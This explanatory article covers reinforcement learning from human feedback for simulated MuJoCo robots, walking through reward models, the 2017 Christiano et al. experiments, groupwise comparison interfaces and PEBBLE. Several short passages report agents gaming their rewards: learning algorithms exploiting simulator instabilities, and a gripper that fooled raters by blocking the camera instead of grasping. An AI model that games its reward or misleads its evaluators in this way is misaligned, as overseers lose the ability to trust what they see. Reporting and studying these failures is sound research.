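# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in robotics and MuJoCo physics control

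## How a simulated robot is trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on a goal that people convey by judging its behaviour, instead of a scoring formula that a programmer writes beforehand. Most people know RLHF from chatbots, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern version, built on deep neural networks, with Atari video games and simulated robots in MuJoCo, a program that computes the physics of jointed bodies.

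### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a robot's controller acts in a series of short time steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, and sends back an action, such as a torque (a turning force) for each motor. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. After each action the controller also receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines the quantity to maximise as the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 for their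 robots, so a reward 200 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

All of this requires a reward that someone can write down, which is possible for a task like hopping forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. At every step it earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large motor commands (0.001 times the sum of the squared actions). The simulator already computes each of these quantities.

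A backflip is harder to specify with a formula. The hopper has to leave the ground, turn once in the air and land on its foot, but a formula that rewards rotation also rewards tumbling along the floor. A bonus for height might help, but the designer would then have to decide how to weigh height against rotation at each moment of the jump. The standard task rules also prevent a backflip, because a default Hopper episode ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

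Cleaning a table raises a different difficulty. Christiano and colleagues use it as an example and point out that the reward must be a function of the robot's sensors. In a simulation, the program that scattered the dirt can count what remains, but a robot in a real kitchen has a camera image, and measuring cleanliness from that image is a separate problem.

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, shows how much work writing rewards can take. Its designers wrote the rewards twice, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Meta-World+*. They first wrote a single formula for carrying an object over a wall, in six stages that ran from positioning the open gripper above the object to lowering it at the goal, and then deleted stages to suit the other tasks. On some tasks, no amount of optimising the resulting reward produced a policy that succeeded often.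 The second time, they wrote 50 mostly separate formulas, and a standard learning algorithm reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the tasks after 20 million steps. The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of algorithm. McLean and colleagues ran one multi-task method, PaCo, on the same ten tasks under both sets of rewards, and it succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old set and 73.6% with the new.

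A reward can also be easy to optimise and still wrong. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) warn in *DeepMind Control Suite* that designers easily write tasks with unforeseen solutions, which they call "cheats", and that learning algorithms are good at finding and exploiting instabilities in the simulated physics. They ran a variety of algorithms on every task and revised the designs until the exploits stopped. Their humanoid is still rewarded for moving at a set speed in any direction, so running backwards or sideways earns as much as running forwards.

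An alternative to writing a reward formula is to demonstrate the behaviour, then either train the robot to imitate it or infer a reward from the demonstration. But nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a body with one leg and no arms. Judging one is much easier. A person who sees two attempts can usually pick the better one, which is all the feedback RLHF requires.

### MuJoCo and the benchmarks built on it

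MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described in 2012. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the engine, earlier robotics simulators worked efficiently in joint angles but either left out contact or needed very small time steps to handle it. Game engines computed contact forces by solving an optimisation problem, but they imposed the joints as numerical constraints, which made simulations of complicated bodies inaccurate and unstable. MuJoCo combined joint coordinates with optimisation-based contact, which suits robots because walking and grasping consist largely of making and breaking contact. Google DeepMind acquired the engine in October 2021, made it free, and opened its source code in May 2022. Training with it has since become much faster. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues,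 2025) presents a framework that trains policies in minutes on a single graphics processor, and the team transferred policies from it to physical humanoids, four-legged robots and arms.

Most experiments on preference learning for robots use one of a few families of tasks built on MuJoCo. The oldest are the Gym tasks, which OpenAI released and the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. The observation is a list of joint positions and velocities, sometimes with other physical quantities, and the action is a list of torques. Hopper has 11 observed numbers and 3 torques. *NS-Gym* (2025) lists 17 observed numbers and 6 torques for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions, and 105 and 8 for the four-legged Ant. The Farama Foundation lists 348 and 17 for Humanoid. A Hopper step covers 0.008 seconds, so a full episode of 1,000 steps covers eight seconds of simulated time.

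The DeepMind Control Suite contains similar bodies. Nearly all its tasks take actions between −1 and 1 and give a reward between 0 and 1 at each of 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000 and scores on different tasks are comparable. Its cheetah has 17 observed numbers and 6 action values, and its 21-joint humanoid has 67 observed numbers and 21 action values.

In Meta-World, a simulated Sawyer arm handles objects instead of walking, with tasks such as opening drawers, closing doors and assembling parts. The observation in every task has 39 numbers, which give the gripper's position and opening and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, at both the current and previous steps, plus the goal's location. The action has four numbers. Three set the hand's displacement, and one controls the fingers.

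*robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) has nine tasks for simulated commercial robot arms, including stacking blocks, opening a door and wiping markings off a whiteboard. The policy can observe joint and object states or camera images. Its action often specifies a hand movement, which a controller converts into joint torques. Even with a reward supplied, the learning algorithm that Zhu and colleagues tested solved only three of the nine tasks. D4RL, the remaining suite, contains recorded behaviour, mostly from MuJoCo bodies, for training without new interaction.

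### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues fit a second neural network, the reward model, to a modest number of human judgements. It takes an observation and an action and returns a number, and it can score millions of steps without a person watching them. Having a person supply the reward at every step would take far too much time, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

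Their procedure has three parts, which run at the same time and feed one another:

1. The policy acts in the simulator. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the resulting behaviour and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
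3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with all the answers collected so far. The updated scores then become the reward in the first part.

At the start the policy is random, and the clips mostly show the robot twitching and falling. Raters can still say in which clip it moved further to the right. The reward model learns this preference, the policy shifts toward the preferred behaviour, and raters can then judge finer differences in the next clips. Raters have to keep answering questions throughout training because the policy keeps reaching situations that earlier clips did not contain. Christiano and colleagues reduce the rate over time, so that once the number of steps has doubled, raters answer about half as many questions per step.

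The program can choose informative pairs for the rater to compare instead of picking them at random. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on a different random resample of the rater's answers. They use each model to predict the rater's choice for a large number of candidate pairs, then send the rater the pairs on which the predictions differ most. They train the policy on the average of the three models' normalised rewards.

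### From comparisons to a reward

A rater gives one answer about two whole clips, while the policy needs a reward for every step. The bridge between them is an assumption about how people choose. Let $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ be the predicted reward for the observation and action at step $t$, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these predictions over the first and second clip. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, puts the probability that the rater prefers the first clip at

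$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The probability that the first clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first clip's sum rises further above the second's. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

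Training then searches for the reward model whose probabilities best match the recorded answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the rater chose the first clip, $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$ if the rater chose the second, and both are $1/2$ for a tie.

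Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The formula then gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ that the rater prefers the first clip. If the rater does, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the rater prefers the second, it is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813. The slope of the loss with respect to $R_1-R_2$ is $P(1 \succ 2)-\mu_1$, which is −0.269 when the rater prefers the first clip and 0.731 when the rater prefers the second. An unexpected answer therefore produces a correction to the reward model nearly three times as large as an expected one.

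A comparison doesn't show which part of a clip decided the rater's choice. If the rater chose a clip for its good landing, training on that choice alone raises the predicted reward of everything in the clip, including the clumsy run-up. The reward model can learn to tell the two apart only because many other clips contain clumsy run-ups without a good landing.

Raters also make mistakes, and with the formula alone, one mistake on an obvious pair can produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability in the example from 0.731 to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$. The predicted probability of either answer never drops below 0.05, however lopsided the pair, so the loss from one wrong answer is at most about 3. Researchers have also tried several other assumptions about how people judge clips.

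#### What comparisons leave open

Add a constant $c$ to the predicted reward of every step. If both clips are $k$ steps long, both sums rise by $kc$, and

$$(R_1+kc)-(R_2+kc)=R_1-R_2,$$

so the probability, and with it the loss, stays exactly where it was. With clips of 50 steps and $c = 0.1$, the sums in the example become 7 and 6, and the predicted preference is still 0.731. Comparisons of equally long clips can fix the rewards only up to such a shift. Equal length is essential here. Had the second clip lasted only 40 steps, its sum would have risen to 5, the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.881.

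Multiplying the rewards, by contrast, changes the predicted probability. Doubling them in the example makes the difference 2 and the probability 0.881, so how consistently raters choose constrains the scale of the rewards. A positive multiplier is harmless to the policy because it doesn't change the ranking of returns. Christiano and colleagues rescale the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy.

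The shift is harmless when all episodes last equally long, because it adds the same amount to every return and changes no ranking, but it can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. For example, if a hopper earns 1 per step and its episode stops when it falls, falling after 100 steps returns 100 and staying up for 1,000 steps returns 1,000. Subtracting 2 from every reward, which no comparison of equally long clips could detect, changes these returns to −100 and −1,000, and the best policy is then to fall over at once. An ending triggered by a fall also carries information about the task that no rater supplied, so Christiano and colleagues gave all their tasks episodes of fixed length. In the robot tasks, they replaced such endings with a penalty, which the reward model had to learn from the comparisons.

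### Online, off-policy and offline training

This loop is a form of online training, in which the policy keeps producing new behaviour as it improves. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which updates the policy from newly gathered experience and then discards that experience. They favoured this family of algorithms because it copes well with a reward that changes during training, as the reward model's output does.

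Off-policy learning makes more use of each step. It stores the step (the observation, the action, the reward and what came next) in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly, even after the policy that produced it has changed. It still collects new experience, however, and Fu and colleagues stress how important this is. They cite work in which strong off-policy algorithms, trained only on recordings of an expert, produced estimates of future return that diverged. The policy being trained comes to favour actions that the expert never took. The recordings contain no evidence about those actions, so without new trials nothing corrects an estimate that is too high.

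Offline training uses only a fixed recording, which has the advantage that nobody has to run a robot during training. Its central difficulty is distribution shift, the mismatch between the behaviour in the recording and the behaviour of the new policy. A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Preference learning is easy to add because researchers can withhold the recorded rewards and have raters compare clips from the recording instead.

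The recordings usually come from D4RL and typically contain about a million steps each. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and a two-legged Walker, D4RL has recordings of a random policy, a half-trained "medium" policy, all the experience stored while training to the medium level, and an even mixture of medium and expert behaviour. In AntMaze, the four-legged Ant moves through mazes and receives a reward only at the goal. The recordings may not contain the full route used in the test, so the algorithm has to join a stretch from A to B with another from B to C. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must hammer a nail or twirl a pen, and the smallest datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations per task. FrankaKitchen places a robot arm in a kitchen with a microwave, a kettle and cabinets. *Minari* (2026), a public library of such recordings, now hosts 31 D4RL datasets and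 50 more from Meta-World.

### Forerunners

Learning from human judgements predates its deep-learning form. Christiano and colleagues trace their basic approach to Riad Akrour and co-workers, who from 2011 on developed preference-based policy search, in which a person ranked whole runs of a system with a few degrees of freedom and the program fitted a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and co-workers (2012) used comparisons of short clips instead, but tested the idea only with simulated answers. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer signalled approval or disapproval as the machine acted, instead of making comparisons. The program learned to predict those signals, in settings simple enough for a good policy to emerge quickly. In robotics, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) worked on active preference learning, in which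 the program chooses the comparisons that should teach it most. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) extended the idea to choosing several questions at a time. Such methods can work with very few answers. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car, and about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. But Katz, Maleki and colleagues point out in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) that an engineer must first list the features that could matter, and that if the list is poor, no weighting of it will match what the user wants. Christiano and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that learned its own features, but this required hundreds of comparisons or more.

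## The first experiments with human raters in MuJoCo

Collecting hundreds of comparisons is practical only if people can answer quickly and their answers are nearly as useful as a written reward. Christiano and colleagues tested both conditions on eight MuJoCo tasks that already had rewards. They hid the reward from the learning algorithm, trained a policy on people's comparisons, and scored the policy with the hidden reward. These tasks didn't need human raters, but their existing rewards let the researchers measure how much performance was lost by relying on human judgement.

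### The design

Four of the tasks used Hopper, Walker, Cheetah and Ant, the walking and running bodies described earlier. The others were Swimmer, a jointed body that propels itself forward; Reacher, an arm whose tip must stay close to a target; and two tasks in which a moving cart has to balance a single or a double pendulum.

For each task, one policy learned from 700 human comparisons. Other policies learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and another learned directly from the true reward. The synthetic answers came from a program that had access to the true reward and always picked the clip with the larger total. Comparing the policy trained on 700 synthetic answers with the one trained on the true reward shows how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons, even when every answer is correct. Comparing it with the policy trained on 700 human answers shows how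 much more is lost by relying on human judgement.

The human raters were mostly contractors who were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips, so 700 answers took between 35 and 58 minutes. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The human results come from a single training run per task, while the other curves average five runs, so small differences between the results from human and synthetic labels could be due to chance.

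### Settings of the learning loop

Several of the settings account for a reward that keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Trust region policy optimization limits how far one update can move the policy, and it relies on that limit to keep the policy trying varied actions. This may not be enough when the reward changes, so Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions random. They left the algorithm's other settings at values that worked for ordinary tasks. Rescaling the predicted rewards also keeps the bonus steady relative to the reward as the reward model changes.

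Each of the three reward models was a network with two layers of 64 units. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers from each network, the share that a random resample leaves out on average. They used these answers to detect overfitting, and adjusted a penalty on large network weights until the loss on the held-back answers was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

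Of the 700 comparisons, 175 showed an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell in proportion to $2{,}000{,}000/(T+2{,}000{,}000)$, where $T$ is the number of simulated steps so far, reaching half its initial value after two million steps and a third after four million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later.

### Keeping the task out of the environment

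Christiano and colleagues changed the tasks so that a fall no longer ended the episode. Otherwise the algorithm could have learned what to do without the raters, and the test would have meant little. When a fall ends the episode and the predicted reward is positive at every step, whatever its exact values, a policy that maximises the return will learn to stay up. The maintainers of imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from human data, point out that an algorithm can solve some common tasks of this kind by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. They cite an experiment in which GAIL, an algorithm meant to copy demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations.

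*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect with two small tasks. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third implementation did the reverse. When episode length can vary, a high score can therefore come from a built-in tendency to prolong or shorten the episode.

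For this reason, the imitation library stops with an error by default if a user tries to train Christiano and colleagues' method on variable-length episodes.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the standard rewards' penalties for large torques. Torque doesn't show in a video, so raters couldn't reliably convey it through comparisons. Removing the penalties made the hidden reward a fairer standard for the raters, but the experiment therefore doesn't test whether people can teach a robot to use its motors gently.

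### Results on the eight tasks

On all eight tasks, training on rewards learned from 700 labels gave nearly the same average performance as training on the true reward, but it was less stable and varied more between runs.

Human labels were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a human label was worth between half a synthetic label and a whole one, depending on the task, so 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. They attribute the irregular progress on Hopper to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule, so the timing of labels evidently can matter as well as their number.

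The exception was Ant, where human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Standing is a step towards walking, so rewarding it helps a policy that cannot yet walk. Ant's written reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the raters' stricter preference for standing.

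More surprisingly, policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than policies trained directly on the reward used to generate those labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. In the published conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus could explain the difference. The bonus is a plausible explanation, since they describe adding it when the policy learned from the reward model.

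Two of the conference's reviewers noticed the same puzzle in the paper by Christiano and colleagues. One argued that synthetic comparisons should do strictly worse than the reward used to generate them, and found the shaping explanation unsatisfying. The other suspected that people judge something closer to value, the reward they expect to follow from a situation, than the reward earned within the clip. That could help explain the Ant result but not the synthetic one, because the program that generated the synthetic comparisons added up only the reward inside each clip. Nobody had separated the possible causes by measuring how closely the learned reward followed the true one.

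### What the raters were told to prefer

The contractors did not decide for themselves what good walking looked like. Christiano and colleagues gave them a rule for each task:

| Task | Clip to prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper | The one whose centre moves further right; if roughly tied, the one whose centre is higher |
| Walker | The same rule as for Hopper |
| Swimmer | The one whose centre moves right faster |
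| Cheetah | The one that moves right faster |
| Ant | The one standing upright or, failing that, with its centre higher; if tied, the one moving right faster |
| Reacher | The one in which the arm's marked point stays closer to the target |
| Pendulum | The one whose pendulum points roughly up |
| Double pendulum | The one with both pendulums up and the cart near the middle of the track |

Hopper's standard reward function gives credit for forward speed and for staying upright. The instructions for raters use nearly the same criteria, ranked as a first priority and a tiebreaker. Michael Munje, who presented the work of Christiano and colleagues in a robot-learning course at the University of Texas in 2023, listed as one of its limitations that the instructions almost seemed like a reward function in text form.

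Some of the rules specified how to combine a robot's performance over the length of a clip. For Reacher, a clip in which the arm was near the target for a while and then far away counted as worse than one in which it stayed at a medium distance throughout. A formula can express the same preference with a penalty that grows faster than the distance, such as the squared distance. The raters applied the rules by eye, estimating distances and speeds from a short video, deciding when two robots were roughly tied, and pressing "can't tell" when they could not follow what was happening.

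For these eight tasks, the labels mostly conveyed a reward that the researchers had already written, with some noise added by the contractors. Even the advantage on Ant came from a sentence in the instructions. The experiment is good evidence that people with no training in robotics can convey a reward through labels in under an hour, but weak evidence about whether the method can learn preferences that nobody has put into words. The researchers could hardly have avoided this limitation if they wanted a score. Had the contractors followed their own taste in walking, a low score on the hidden reward might have meant only that they liked a different walk.

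### Behaviours without a written reward

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method, with the same settings, on two behaviours for which the benchmark had no reward. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during that hour of human time. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the rater watched at most 45 minutes of this experience, or about 1%, and the reward model scored the rest.

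The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It was

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b),$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the height of the torso, $p$ adds up each motor command times the speed of its joint, and $b$ is the backward speed. A policy trained on this formula did learn to flip, although OpenAI calls the result a lot less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. So the backflip was not out of reach for a hand-written reward. Comparisons roughly halved the human time and, in the researchers' eyes, produced a better-looking flip.

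These labels are closer to human preferences in the ordinary sense, because the rater relied on an idea of a good backflip rather than a formula. But the evidence is weaker, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves, chose the goals, and judged the finished behaviour from videos, with no score to check their judgements against. Judging by eye can also mislead. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a gripper seemed to be holding an object when it was only blocking the camera's view of it.

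### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 synthetic labels and averaging five runs on each MuJoCo task. The method did much worse when the comparisons were between single frames instead of clips, and it would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

They also trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, supplied by a program, instead of learning from comparisons. Exact scores contain more information than comparisons, yet on the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better. This is probably because rewards vary widely in size, which makes them hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the model to put two clips in the right order. People also found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

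On some tasks, asking about the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed most led to worse performance than asking about random pairs. Disagreement measures the models' uncertainty about an answer, but that answer may do little to improve the policy. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by how much the answers were expected to help. Asking questions only at the start of training seriously hurt performance, because the reward model then captured only part of the true reward.

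Continuing to question raters also has a weakness, because they can compare only behaviour that the policy produces. Freire and colleagues tested an implementation of the method on a task with ten choices between two actions, where only one sequence earns any reward. A policy that acts at random finds it about once in 1,024 attempts. With comparisons generated from the true reward, the method did worse than algorithms that could copy a demonstration. Results on their tasks also varied a good deal between runs.

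Freire and colleagues suspect that the policy can learn to avoid good situations before raters have judged them. When no clip has shown a situation, the reward model's prediction for it is arbitrary, and probably lower than its prediction for a mediocre situation that raters have already approved. The policy then learns to avoid the new situation, so raters never get to correct the prediction. The researchers tried slowing down the policy's learning, adding a bonus for situations that were rare in the comparisons, and taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips. All three raised the score on the ten-choice task. The random actions gave the steadiest results overall, while the bonus did poorly on two tasks with many possible states, probably because it led the policy to explore too much.

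Clip length also affects how much of the raters' time the method uses. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so shortening a clip below one or two seconds saved them little time. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the roughly $25 spent on computing.

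### Comparing groups of clips

*Gathering human feedback* describes RL-Teacher, OpenAI's open-source version of the system, which includes a web page where a rater watches clips and gives feedback. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) redesigned the rater's interface in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their program sorts recent clips of the robot into a tree by how similar the behaviours are, and draws the tree as a ring. The rater clicks on two branches, watches the clips in each, moves or removes any that don't belong, and then picks the better group. Lines across the ring connect clips that the rater has already compared, so the rater can see what is left to compare.

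One such judgement produces several preferences. The program pairs clips across the two groups, forming as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group and using every clip at least once, so a choice between groups of eight and five yields eight preferences. Policies trained on all possible pairs, 40 in this example, often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

The program can also suggest groups, using a version of the 2017 disagreement rule. It scores a pair of groups by

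$$s = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\,v_{\text{within}}+\epsilon},$$

where $v_{\text{between}}$ and $v_{\text{within}}$ are the average disagreement of the reward models over pairs from different groups and from the same group. The ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's is $r$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rule favours groups of similar size whose members resemble one another but whose relative merit is still uncertain.

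With this interface, Kompatscher and colleagues taught Hopper to do a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, Walker to do the splits from 616 in 40 minutes, and Half-Cheetah to stand up from 601 in about 35 minutes. That is about one preference every two seconds for the double backflip, compared with 3 to 5 seconds per answer in 2017, but the 1,032 preferences came from a smaller number of separate decisions. As with the original backflip, the researchers themselves trained the behaviours and had no reward to score them with.

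Kompatscher and colleagues tested the interface more systematically with simulated raters on six tasks, four of them in the MuJoCo family used above or close to it. On Hopper, the average final reward was 1,221 with pairs and 2,053 with groups that the simulated rater chose. On Walker, it was 92 with pairs and 603 with groups. Across all six tasks, they report a gain of 69%, which appears to be a difference on a normalised scale, not a ratio of rewards. Part of the gain came from having more preferences, since the rater who chose groups supplied 690 on average and the pairwise rater 400. When both had to supply the same number, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The simulated rater also used the hidden true rewards to choose a good spread of groups, which a person would have to do by eye.

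Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning then used both interfaces to train Hopper, giving 21 minutes of feedback on each. Their instructions repeated the 2017 rule almost word for word, telling them to judge movement to the right first and then height. With groups, they gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of these contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The policies earned 1,043 on average with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups produced the better policy in seven of the ten cases, but the sample was too small for Kompatscher and colleagues to claim a significant difference.

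The error rates give a rough check on the assumption that 10% of answers are random. A rater who guesses on a tenth of the pairs and answers the rest correctly gets about 5% wrong. The experts' error rate of 12.8% is well above that, but it includes mistakes on close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. Some of the "errors" may also be answers that followed the written rule where it disagreed with the true reward.

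The participants found groups more efficient but harder to use. The participant who trained the study's best policy described pairs as quick and less mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the group interface for trained, attentive raters and for rounds of fewer than 200 clips, because one careless judgement about two groups adds several wrong preferences.

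## Experiments with simulated raters

Each of the ten experts who tried the group interface gave 42 minutes of feedback, but the trial still did not show which interface was better. Most researchers avoid this difficulty by replacing the rater with a scripted teacher, a program that answers using the benchmark's hidden reward. A program of this kind produced the synthetic labels of 2017.

### Why researchers use a program as the rater

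Researchers use simulated raters mainly to save time. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used up to 50,000 comparisons on their hardest tasks. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to label one training run, and the researchers ran every experiment ten times. A program answers immediately and costs almost nothing. It also applies the same rule to every method, so no method can do better just because it got a more attentive rater.

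A scripted teacher also lets researchers score the finished policy with the same reward that produced the teacher's answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that nobody has access to that reward when the teacher is a real person.

An experiment with simulated raters shows how many comparisons an algorithm needs to recover a reward that somebody has already written. It can also isolate the effect of a particular kind of error, because the researcher decides how the rater errs. But it can't show whether people could have answered the same questions. A perfect simulated rater always ranks two clips correctly, even if their total rewards differ by a thousandth of a point. In the PEBBLE experiments on Meta-World, the clips were only 10 steps long, compared with 50 on the DeepMind Control Suite. When clips were very short, the human raters of 2017 spent most of their time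 working out what they were looking at, so the number of simulated answers isn't a reliable measure of the hours people would need.

The scripted teacher judges a clip by the sum of its rewards, as the Bradley-Terry reward model assumes, so the experiment can't show whether people judge clips differently. If the benchmark's reward has a flaw, the teacher's labels pass it on to the policy, and the final score counts the resulting behavior as success.

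### How PEBBLE saves comparisons

PEBBLE keeps the reward model and the loss from 2017 but changes how the robot gathers experience and learns from it. Many later methods, including REBEL, build on PEBBLE.

Training begins without a rater, because clips of a random policy tell the reward model little and are hard for a person to judge. PEBBLE first trains the policy to reach as many different states as possible. It gives the robot an artificial reward for novelty,

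$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log \lVert s_t-s_t^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $s_t^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the states stored so far. A state that closely resembles many stored ones earns little, while an unfamiliar one earns more. Averaged over the stored states, this logarithm gives an estimate (up to constants) of their entropy, which measures how widely they are spread. This phase lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes. The first clips that the rater sees then show varied and more coherent movement, so each early answer carries more information.

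The rater then answers comparisons in batches, one every 20,000 steps on the Control Suite. With the largest budget, 1,400 comparisons, Walker and Cheetah each need ten batches. PEBBLE usually picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, rather than those on which the three reward models disagree most.

Between batches, the policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC trains a network called the critic to estimate the return from taking an action in a given state. It trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated returns, while keeping those actions somewhat random. SAC needs much less new experience than the algorithm used in 2017. It therefore also needs fewer comparisons, because raters have to keep answering while the policy is learning.

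Christiano and colleagues had avoided off-policy learning because the reward model changes during training. If an early reward model gives 0.8 to a step in which the robot is kneeling, and later answers lower this to −0.3, a stored step with the old reward would keep teaching the critic that kneeling is good. PEBBLE solves this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, which requires only extra computing time. Each new answer can change the reward for everything the robot has done so far, including its movements before the rater gave any answers.

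#### Results on the two benchmarks

On the Control Suite, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. With 1,400, it performed as well as SAC trained directly on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer algorithm that, like the one used originally, learns only from fresh experience. Even with up to 2,100 comparisons, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward. The fair comparison for each method is its own algorithm trained on the true reward, because SAC and PPO differ in strength even when both receive that reward.

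Handling objects took many more labels. Lee and colleagues used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button. For opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, they used 25,000 and 50,000. They varied the starting and goal positions, which makes the tasks harder than the standard fixed-position versions. On all six tasks, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC with the true reward and beat the PPO version.

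When the steps were added one at a time on Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly and pretraining improved it further. Pretraining also helped the PPO version on Quadruped and Walker, although PPO, unlike SAC, could not keep learning from the experience gathered in that phase.

Careful selection of pairs seems to help mainly when the task is hard. Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing random pairs on Quadruped but made no difference on Walker and Cheetah. On Meta-World, it made little difference on the easier tasks and generally helped on the others. This fits the mixed results of 2017, when choosing pairs by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks.

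### The Walker's one-legged gait

The PEBBLE team also acted as raters themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflip. This is a large reduction, although the two figures are only loosely comparable because both teams judged their own results from video. The PEBBLE team could also choose which leg the Quadruped waved and which direction a body spun, which suggests that the behaviour came from their answers.

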